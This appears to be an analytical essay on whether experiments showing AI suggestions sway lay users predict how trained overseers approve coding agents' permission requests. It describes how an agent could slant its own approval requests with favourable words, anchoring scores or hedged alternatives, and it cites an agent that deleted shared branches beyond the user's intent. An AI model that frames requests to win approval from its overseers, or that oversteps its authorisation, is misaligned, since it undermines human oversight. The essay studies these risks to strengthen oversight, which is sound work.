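# Do studies of how AI suggestions sway ordinary users predict how trained overseers approve AI actions?

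## The question, and how a suggestion can change an approval

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and move data, in a series of steps that it chooses as it goes. Developers usually limit what an agent may do alone. When an action would exceed those limits, the agent stops and sends a person an approval request, a message asking for permission. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. According to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the agent asks a human to approve commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits to files outside the permitted folders, visits to a new website, and some calls to outside apps. The person who answers may know little about the action beyond what the agent has written.

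Researchers have run many experiments on how a language model's suggestions shift people's opinions and choices, for instance when a model offers to complete their sentences as they write a short text. Most participants are members of the public doing a brief task with little to lose. It is an open question whether the results reliably apply to a trained person deciding on an AI agent's request, and the answer matters to anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard.

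### One request, two descriptions

Suppose an agent that maintains a shop's database proposes to delete old records. It could write, "Delete 41,200 rows dated before 2023 from the customer orders table. No restore point exists." Or it could write, "Routine cleanup: clear 41,200 stale pre-2023 rows out of the customer orders table. No restore point exists." Both messages accompany the same command and disclose the missing restore point. The second adds only the words "routine", "cleanup" and "stale", which express a judgement about the deletion but add no checkable fact.

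If two large, randomly assigned groups of reviewers each see one version, and 60% approve the plain version while 72% approve the other, the suggestion effect is 12 percentage points. In general, a suggestion effect is the difference in a person's opinion or decision caused by an AI system's suggestion or wording, with the facts held constant. Psychologists would call this example a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. Suggestions can also work through anchoring, in which a first number or answer draws a later judgement closer to it, as when an agent puts "low risk, 2 out of 10" at the top of a request and the reviewer's own estimate ends up close to 2.

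Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the agent had first asked for approval to do some "cleaning up old branches, as requested", it would have repeated the user's words accurately without making clear that the command would delete branches on the shared server.

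A request is model-framed when the AI system that wants to act also writes the description, the reasons or the options. For example, the tool definition in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* has a "justification" field, which the agent fills in only when it asks for wider permissions, using one sentence to explain why it wants to run the command. Such an explanation can be slanted even if the agent has no bad intent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions also includes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. An agent that believes a shared table is a test copy will describe deleting it as harmless.

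The condition "with the facts held constant" excludes much of what could go wrong when a model frames a request. If an agent drops the sentence about the missing restore point, it changes the reviewer's information, and a resulting rise in approvals is an effect of the omission. Real requests mix omission, error and wording, so researchers have to deliberately isolate the effect of suggestion alone.

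In one setting, Anthropic uses a second model to approve an agent's actions. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the bare commands, but the engineers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When they restored the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions. They suspect that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less room to influence the decision. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the tool outputs were restored at the same time, and it is no evidence about people. OpenAI's automated reviewer does see the updates that the agent has shown to the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning.

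### Lay users and overseers

A lay user is a study participant with no training in the task and no responsibility for its outcome. An overseer is someone whose job includes approving or rejecting actions an AI system proposes.

A typical overseer today is a software developer using a coding agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use such agents and then surveyed 115 more, about 70% of whom had worked in IT for six years or longer. Their training is in software, which is not quite the same as training in judging an agent's requests. Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. Being a "trained overseer" is therefore a matter of degree. A database administrator counts as trained when approving a deletion, but may be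 closer to a lay user when approving a change to the firewall.

Five differences separate the two groups, and any of them could make a result from one group a bad guide to the other.

The most obvious difference between ordinary users and trained overseers is expertise. The administrator knows which database tables a shop can do without, and this knowledge may protect against automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It may also encourage the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's correct advice in favour of one's own judgement. The stakes also differ, since a participant who accepts a bad suggestion in an online study loses at most a small bonus, whereas an overseer can lose a customer's data. Practitioners say they take more care when the stakes are higher. Of the 107 who answered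 the questions on permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, though, and people tend to report more care than they take.

Overseers face time pressure and repetition that study participants usually don't. A participant has set aside time for the study, but an approval request interrupts an overseer's other work, and the overseer may have already answered thirty like it that day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval requests as a person handles more of them, and an experiment with a dozen decisions is unlikely to produce it.

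The remaining difference is the ability to check a proposed action independently of the AI system's account, which takes time, effort and knowledge. Checking is easy in the database example, because the administrator can count the rows and see which programs still read them. Checking a two-hundred-line script can be more work than doing the task by hand. Even a cautious overseer may still rely on the agent's account. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed responds to deletion requests by asking "why do you want to delete this?", which is sensible, but the answer also comes from the agent.

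### Why the share of bad approvals is not enough

Most research on overseers measures the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that reviewers approve. This rate is important, but it does not measure how a suggestion affects their decisions.

A reviewer who approves every request has an unsafe approval rate of 100% but a suggestion effect of zero, because no wording could change the decision. A more careful reviewer might approve 5% of harmful requests when the agent describes them plainly and 25% when it describes them as routine. The careful reviewer is far safer in both conditions, even though the wording affects only this reviewer. Plainer descriptions would help the careful reviewer but not the careless one, who needs fewer requests, automatic blocking of the worst ones, or reassignment.

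An agent's wording can only influence a reviewer who reads it, and practitioners read different parts of a request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they skim requests, 31.8% said they check the file that the request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or the title. A reviewer who looks only at the file name can't be swayed by the agent's prose, but might approve as many bad actions as one who relies almost entirely on a title the agent wrote.

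Unsafe approval rates can easily be confused with the effect of a suggestion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which overreached, meaning that they went beyond what the user had authorised. One group approved actions individually, a second had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote four standing rules in advance. When an overreaching action did appear in a permission prompt, the groups approved it 40.3%, 46.1% and 66.8% of the time, respectively. These rates don't show whether agents can talk people into approving actions, because the study compared permission systems rather than different wordings of the same request. The effect of a suggestion could be large or zero. The groups' rates should also be compared with care, since people with standing rules saw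 only the actions their rules had sent back to them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) comes closer to the right design. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions on an agent's proposals, with 20 people assigned to each of four displays. The first display was a conventional prompt, and the second added the exact arguments of the action. The other two also showed the relevant policy and the agent's earlier steps. These two contained identical facts, but one listed the earlier steps by time and the other linked them to their cumulative consequence. Any difference in approvals between these two has to come from presentation, as in a suggestion effect. The study also includes both legitimate and unsafe requests, so it can distinguish better judgement from a general reluctance to approve. However, the researchers arranged the facts to help the reviewer, whereas an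 agent writing its own request has a task to finish. The participants were also unpaid volunteers from social media communities, who are closer to lay users than to overseers.

### What it means for a result to carry over

Transfer means using a result from one group and setting to predict what happens in another. The prediction can be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size. Suppose lay users approve the "routine cleanup" version 12 points more often than the plain one. The direction transfers if overseers also approve it more often, by any margin. The size transfers if their margin is near 12 points. If the lay study measured opinions, such as ratings of how safe the deletion seems, the full shift in ratings may reappear among overseers without changing any rejection to an approval.

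Predicting the direction of an effect and predicting its size are separate claims and need separate evidence. Social scientists use "external validity" to mean whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it. *Sign congruence external validity and replication* shows formally that comparing the signs of two findings and comparing their magnitudes address different concepts of external validity. The direction of an effect is enough to justify a simple precaution, such as having the software rather than the agent write the description. A company that wants to estimate how many extra bad approvals to expect in a year also needs to know the effect's size.

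Between a study and its target, four things can differ: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the context. The suggestion effect in a study is

P(approve | favourable wording) − P(approve | neutral wording)

for *these* people, given *this* suggestion, on *this* measure, in *this*, setting. To predict the same quantity for overseers is to assume either that none of the four matters or that one can correct for those that do.

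Study participants and trained overseers differ in expertise. The treatment differs when the study's suggestion was an autocompleted sentence about social media and the overseer sees a justification attached to a command. The outcome differs when the study recorded an attitude on a scale and the overseer gives a yes or no with consequences. Stakes, time pressure, repetition and the effort of checking are mostly differences in context, although what people can check also depends on what they know.

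Weighting a study's results can account for a feature only if that feature varied within the study. If some participants were programmers, an analyst can check whether the wording moved them less and give their answers more weight when predicting for a population of programmers. This works as long as the programmers who joined do not differ from other programmers in some unmeasured way that also affects how easily wording moves them. If nobody in the study stood to lose anything, weighting cannot recover the effect of high stakes, so somebody has to argue from a theory of how stakes work or run another experiment. The cleanest one is a paired experiment, which uses the same design on a lay sample and an expert sample and compares the effects. *Sign congruence external validity and replication* warns that replication can mislead people about external validity when study designs do not match,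 and comparing a lay study of opinions with an expert study of approvals would confound at least two of the four differences.

### When a change of belief changes the decision

An approval is a yes or a no, and a person's confidence can move a long way without crossing from one to the other. A small model makes this exact. Let *p* be the overseer's probability that the action is safe, *B* the benefit of letting a safe action run, and *H* the harm of letting a bad one run, both measured against rejecting the request. Approving is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

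p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p / (1 − p) > H / B.

The left side of the second form is the odds that the action is safe, so the overseer approves when those odds exceed the ratio of harm to benefit. If a bad deletion would take fifty hours to repair and a good one saves an hour, the odds have to be better than 50 to 1. In the model, a favourable description raises the perceived odds by a factor *k*.

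The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 97% of requests of this type are safe, so the overseer starts with odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, that the action is safe. This happens to match the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but that approval rate doesn't measure how many requests are safe. The overseer then checks and finds that a billing program read the table last week. If such a finding is ten times as likely when a deletion is harmful as when it is safe, it lowers the odds to about 3.2 to 1. If the words "routine cleanup" have a *k* of 3, they raise the odds back to about 9.7 to 1.

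| Harm-to-benefit ratio (H/B) | Checked, neutral wording (odds 3.2) | Checked, favourable wording (odds 9.7) | No check, neutral wording (odds 32) | No check, favourable wording (odds 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | reject | approve | approve | approve |
| 20 | reject | reject | approve | approve |
| 50 | reject | reject | reject | approve |

In the table, the favourable wording flips the decision of the overseer who has checked when H/B is 5 but not when it is 20, and it flips the decision of the overseer who has not checked when H/B is 50. A favourable wording changes the decision only when H/B lies between the odds under the neutral wording and *k* times those odds. Over many requests with the same starting odds, the suggestion effect is the share whose H/B falls in this range. If that is true of 8 requests in 100, the effect is 8 percentage points, even though the wording tripled the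 perceived odds in all 100.

In the middle row, an overseer who looks at the billing program's activity rejects the deletion and one who does not look approves it, whichever description they read. If the deletion is harmful, the unchecked approvals count towards the unsafe approval rate but not towards a suggestion effect.

In this model, an effect on opinions is also an unreliable guide to the effect on decisions. The same *k* of 3 raises confidence that the action is safe from 76% to 91% for the overseer who checked, and from 97% to 99% for the one who did not. On a rating scale the first shift looks large and the second looks like noise, yet either can turn a rejection into an approval, depending on H/B. Higher stakes do not always protect against this. When H/B is 20, wording cannot change the decision of the overseer who did not check, but when H/B is 50, wording determines it. At 200,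 that overseer rejects the action whatever the agent writes.

An overseer can be right to let the wording influence them. If an agent writes "routine" three times as often before safe deletions as before harmful ones, the word is evidence that a deletion is safe, and the correct *k* is 3. If the agent calls its deletions routine whether or not it has understood what the table is for, the correct *k* is 1. An overseer can learn which kind of agent they have only by checking, at least sometimes, how the deletions turned out.

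The model's most important simplification is that it treats the check and the wording as separate. The word "routine" may work mainly by persuading the overseer that a check is unnecessary. If so, the overseer checks after reading the neutral version and arrives at odds of 3.2, but skips the check after reading the favourable version and arrives at odds of 97. The perceived odds then differ by a factor of 30 instead of 3, and the decision flips in every row of the table. An experiment that gives participants nothing to check cannot detect this effect, however carefully it measures *k*.

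## What the studies of lay users found

Most experiments on AI suggestions ask participants for an opinion on a public question, which leaves them little to check. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a writing assistant that favours one side of a debate changes what its users think as well as what they write.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

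The researchers recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion on whether social media is good for society and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote alone. Another 508 wrote with an assistant that argued social media is good, and 491 wrote with one that argued it is bad.

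The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the draft to the model with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad). A continuation then appeared in grey, which participants could accept word by word with the tab key, replace by asking for another, or ignore by typing on. Raters judged that 86% of a sample of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

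Five hundred other people labelled the sentences in the finished posts. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for whichever view their assistant favoured.

Convenience explains some of this influence. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted posts by 0.38 among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose their own pace, and those in a hurry may also have cared less about the topic, so time pressure may not be the cause of this difference. Convenience also doesn't explain all of the influence, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions.

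The more important result came from a survey after the writing. In it, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues report shifts of d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small. The effect on the posts themselves was more than twice as large, at d = 0.5, so people seem to have written much that they did not come to believe.

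The design has two weaknesses. First, the researchers did not record anyone's opinion before the task, because they worried that people would then feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, and the assistant had slightly shifted even those recollections. Random assignment protects the main comparison from this problem. Second, the control group never saw the assistant's arguments, which random assignment doesn't fix. The survey result therefore combines the effect of reading some arguments, which is all an overseer does, with the effect of writing alongside a machine that supplies them.

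### The 2026 experiments

Several of the same researchers addressed both problems in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered both, meaning they filed their hypotheses before collecting data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. The rest read a static list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. All participants later answered questions about their opinion on testing, mixed with questions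 on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

The opinion scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". Participants who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That is about an eighth of the scale's range. Very different patterns could produce this average. It would shift by half a point if half the participants each moved one step, or if one in eight moved from "no" to "yes" and the rest did not move. For approval decisions, the second pattern would mean many reversals, while the first might mean few.

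The static list had a weaker effect than the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant's influence comes partly from leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. This comparison is the most useful one in the study for applying the result to overseers, because reading a list of arguments is much closer to reading an approval request than co-writing an essay is. It suggests that the half-point shift overstates how much the same arguments would sway someone who only reads them.

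Another result seems to point the other way. About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes also shifted. Williams-Ceci takes this as a sign that just seeing suggestions may be enough to have this effect. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the static list, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may already have differed from the control group. They were also writing an essay as the suggestions appeared, and a suggestion can influence the next sentence even if the writer types every word.

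The other experiment had the baseline that the first lacked, because the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who used it moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not. The shift is therefore not limited to one mild topic or one old model.

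Roughly three-quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News reports, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers had expected a warning to help, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

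Knowing about a bias does sometimes weaken persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who held a misconception about economics had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the view most economists hold. The model persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. One possible reconciliation is that people more readily discount a source they think is working for the other side than one they are only told leans one way. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each suggestion to have any effect. A permission prompt could easily include such a warning, but these experiments did not test one.

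### Suggestions that change a choice

An overseer's approval is a decision rather than an opinion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured a decision directly. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, without telling the participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five current models.

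When the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4% who did so with the search page. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the share rose to 61.2%. Both chatbot conditions used the same interface, so the 34.4-percentage-point difference comes from what the model wrote. This difference did not vary significantly between the five models.

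This very large effect on a real choice is the strongest reason to take the lay findings seriously as a warning about approvals. But the facts varied along with the wording, so the effect can't be attributed to suggestion alone. The persuading models embellished the sponsored books, made false claims about them in a few cases, and gave less information about the alternatives.

Participants also had little reason to resist. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, so a reader who took the sponsored title probably got something about as good as the one they would otherwise have picked. After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar, and in every condition more than 60% did so, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues stress that people who had been talked into a book kept it as often as everyone else, which they see as a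 sign of real conviction. But the same figures show that most participants did not care much which book they had. In the previous section's model, these choices were close to the threshold, whereas approving the deletion of a customer table is close to it only for some overseers and some tables.

The chatbot's persuasion techniques may carry over to approval decisions better than its success rate does. The best predictor of users choosing a sponsored book was hedging about the alternatives, with the model attaching caveats and warnings to the books it wasn't promoting. The next best was describing those books flatly and briefly. The study didn't control when the models used these techniques, so the analysis can't show that hedging caused the choices. Still, it suggests checking how approval requests describe the alternatives, which is easy to overlook. For example, an agent might describe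 deleting old records plainly but slant the request by adding that archiving them "would be slower and could cause complications".

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding the facts constant. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots, all of which gave the same accurate budget information. One was neutral, one framed the information to favour a cut, and one framed it to favour an increase. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, their preferences moved in the direction of the framing, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some of those who resisted ended up holding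 their original position more strongly.

The researchers describe their experiment as exploratory, and it has a serious gap in its data because 178 of the 514 people they recruited dropped out or did not complete enough of the conversation to count. If people who disliked a chatbot's framing were more likely to leave, the reported average shift is too large. The paper also refers to budget choices, but participants only stated preferences and did not allocate any money. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about decisions, although it had the best control over the facts.

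In two other experiments, participants only read what a model had produced. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They switched on 32.7% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Their binary judgements shifted without any co-writing or arguments. However, participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's, whereas an overseer usually reads the agent's account before judging. The order probably matters, because answering first should make people less likely to change their minds.

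In the remaining experiment, seventy people read either original product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for the originals, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. The task is very much like an overseer's, since overseers also read a model's summaries of things they have not seen themselves. But the 32-point gap shows the effect of summaries that go badly wrong, because the researchers had looked for cases of extreme reframing, such as clearly negative reviews that became positive, as MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains. Such cases are rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), a related paper from the same university, found that four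 older models changed the overall sentiment of a text in about 22% of cases, but turned a negative product review positive in only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries. The average effect of reading summaries must therefore be far smaller than 32 points. A summary that leaves out the complaints also withholds facts, so again wording is only part of the cause.

### Do the mechanisms need a writer?

Whether these findings apply to an overseer depends partly on why the suggestions worked, which nobody has established. Jakesch and colleagues say they cannot determine the mechanism, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed its experiments to isolate one. But the proposed explanations have different implications for a person who reads a request and presses approve.

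The explanation most specific to these experiments is that people come to believe what they write. Psychologists have several accounts of how this happens. In the cognitive dissonance account, people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, so they adjust the belief. In the self-perception account, they infer what they think partly from what they have just done. In the biased scanning account, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and these are still easy to recall when people answer the survey question.

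Dissonance and self-perception should have much less influence on an overseer, who reads a request but writes none of it. But biased scanning can happen without writing. For example, the word "routine" in a request may remind a database administrator of past harmless cleanups before they think to ask which programs still use the table. I therefore expect the effect to be weaker on an overseer than on a co-writer, but there is no good reason to expect it to vanish, since the experiments on faces and reviews show that reading alone can sway people.

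The overseer often did write the original instruction. When an agent asks to go ahead with "cleaning up old branches, as requested", it repeats the overseer's own words, and refusing can feel like going back on that instruction. If so, the writing mechanism applies here to a small degree. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by comparing requests that quote the user with requests that don't.

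Suggestions may also work because people fail to notice the slant. In the social media experiment, 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions matched their opinion, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. People seem to detect a slant by comparing it with a view they already hold. An overseer with no view of a particular command has nothing to compare the request with and sees only one version of it, so a slant would probably go unnoticed in many approvals. Overseers do know that the agent wrote the request and is trying to finish a task, but the failed warnings suggest that such general knowledge offers little protection.

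It is less clear that suggestions work because people don't notice them. Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". These participants were about twice as good at identifying the promoted books, yet 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant difference from the unlabelled condition. Another group talked to a chatbot instructed to hide its intent. They noticed the promotion least, but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, because the model had toned down its pitch to avoid detection. An agent's request could therefore succeed even if it were visibly one-sided.

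Weak prior opinions are the remaining candidate. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and the resistance that Wise and colleagues saw came from people whose politics clashed with the chatbot's framing. But the 2026 experiments found shifts on the death penalty, where many people presumably have firm views. So weak opinions may make people easier to sway, but they may not be necessary for a shift.

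For overseers, the answer depends on the request. Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about whether a given agent should run a given command at a given time. But an experienced administrator may have a firm rule about the type of action, such as never deleting production data without a restore point, and should be about as hard to sway with a favorable adjective as someone with a political conviction. A developer who has to approve a change to an unfamiliar firewall resembles the participants in the social media experiment in having neither an opinion nor a rule.

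People may also defer to a source they consider competent. When the writing assistant contradicted participants' opinions, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. An overseer has better grounds for deference, because the agent has usually read the files and run the tests, and may well have more information about the state of the system than the overseer does. In this respect, overseers seem more likely to be influenced than essay writers, even when their deference is sensible.

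The experiments shared several conditions that matter for predicting how overseers would behave. Wrong answers harmed no one, and almost every participant did the task in one short session. Checking was usually impossible or irrelevant. In the book experiment, a quick web search would have exposed an exaggerated description, but the researchers asked participants not to search.

| Study | People | Task | Outcome | Stakes | Duration | What participants could check |
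|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 US adults | Write a post with an opinionated assistant | Opinions in the post and in a later survey | None; $1.50 for taking part | About 6 minutes | Little; a question of opinion |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 2,582 online participants | Write a short essay with a biased assistant | Attitude on a five-point scale | No consequence for the answer | One essay; in one experiment, also a survey weeks earlier | Little; questions of opinion |
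| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 US e-book readers | Choose a book through search or a chatbot | Whether the chosen book was sponsored | A book worth $3 to $10; $2 for taking part | About 11 minutes | Descriptions on the screen; no web search |
| Wise and colleagues | 336 US adults | Discuss defence spending with a chatbot | Stated preference on an eight-point scale | None; a small payment | One conversation of at least six exchanges | Little; a question of values |
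| Glickman and Sharot | Lay participants | Judge faces, then see an AI system's answer | Whether they changed their answer | No harm from a wrong answer | 300 trials | Their own first judgement |
| UC San Diego review experiment | 70 participants | Read product reviews or AI summaries of them | Stated intention to buy | None; no purchase | One reading task | Summary readers did not see the original review |

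## Three views on whether the findings carry over

Trained overseers work under different conditions from the ordinary users in these studies, and researchers disagree about whether and how the differences change the effect of AI suggestions. On the carry-over view, AI suggestions sway overseers about as much as anyone else. On the shrinkage view, the effect is smaller in people who know the task and are accountable for the result. On the growth view, overseers are easier to sway than volunteers in a short study because of their working conditions.

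Only the growth view comes from people writing about AI agents. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from older automated systems, medicine, the military and everyday chatbot use. The numbered arguments below therefore set out each view's claims in order and add any step needed to apply them to an overseer reading a request framed by the model. To compare predictions, suppose again that lay users approve the "routine cleanup" version of the database deletion 12 percentage points more often than the plain version.

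### The effects carry over

In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, the science writer Tim Requarth (2026) doubts that expertise helps people notice when AI has shifted their sense of a problem. He describes a colleague, a neuroscientist, who asks AI systems for feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about their influence because, she told him, her "mind is active". He accepts that she can tell when a suggestion gets the science wrong, but he thinks noticing a shift in her sense of the problem takes a different ability. She could reject every suggestion and still end up working on questions that came from the AI's feedback.

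The research behind this view predates language models. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people working with automated systems. They concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also concluded that both groups show complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

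The argument runs as follows:

1. A suggestion works by directing attention and giving judgement a starting point, and people often fail to notice that it has done so.
2. Expertise improves what people know about a subject, but not their awareness of what has influenced them.
3. Practice, training and warnings do not remove the effect.
4. An overseer reading a request relies on the same attention and judgement as a lay user reading a suggestion.

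Therefore the wording of a request will sway an overseer in the same direction as a lay user, and by a similar amount.

Requarth's best evidence that expertise doesn't bring self-awareness is a study of estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. Researchers gave them property listings with manipulated prices, and the agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted it, but the agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement. A listing price normally gives a buyer some information about a house, so being influenced by one isn't obviously a mistake. But in another of his examples, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence and anchored on the result, which had no bearing on the case.

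Knowing about AI may not help either. In a study that Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and novices, but experts could still have much less of it. In their model, the errors depend on the person, the situation and the automated system together. They reviewed errors such as following a faulty aid, not differences between two wordings of the same advice. The main support for "by a similar amount" comes from estate agents, who were pricing houses rather than approving AI actions.

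If the carry-over view is right, the "routine cleanup" wording should raise approvals by roughly 12 points among database administrators too. They would catch more false statements about the table than lay users would, but the word "routine" would still sway them. Even an administrator who disagreed that the rows were stale might spend the available minute on that question and never ask which programs still read them. Most administrators would also deny that the wording had influenced them.

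People who hold the shrinkage view deny the fourth premise. They think that someone responsible for a database reads differently from someone paid a small fixed sum to finish a survey. Requarth concedes that nobody has tracked whether scientists' thinking shifts without their noticing when they use AI in their own field, and that science may select for people who are harder to influence. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to be an exception. This is good advice for an expert who feels immune, but a company can't use it to estimate how large the effect on its administrators will be.

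### The effects shrink

Many participants who follow bad advice in experiments have no reason to do otherwise. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, used this to explain why some studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons or evidence for their recommendations) found automation bias and others did not. They looked at who had taken part in the studies and what the participants had been asked to do.

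Five of the studies that found bias used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers made judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more studies recruited people with relevant training but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three others gave experts a task that matched their real job and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts tasks suited to their expertise. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

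The pattern is striking, but it rests on few studies and an inconsistent count (the survey reports that nine studies found bias, but its breakdown adds up to ten). Most of the studies that found bias also asked participants for predictions, which are harder than judgements about the present and may by themselves increase reliance on AI. Comparing separate studies cannot show whether knowledge, motivation or an easier task made the difference. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey had tested a system on the specialists it was meant for.

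Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, make a more direct case for training. They studied cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Cadets learn about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, and they can expect to use AI systems in combat, so they have a personal reason to learn when to trust them. The researchers also considered that officers might over-rely on AI because battles are fast, because they know their own limits, or because they lack the technical knowledge to see the system's limits. In the experiment, the cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm less often than similar members of the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people with "training and habituation" can use military AI safely and effectively, though they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

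Put as an argument about approvals, the view is:

1. Lay participants follow AI suggestions largely because they know little about the task, answer for nothing and gain nothing by checking.
2. Trained overseers know the task, answer for the outcome and have both reason and opportunity to check.
3. People in that position judge the proposed action itself, which leaves its description less to influence.

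Therefore suggestion effects will be smaller in overseers than in lay users.

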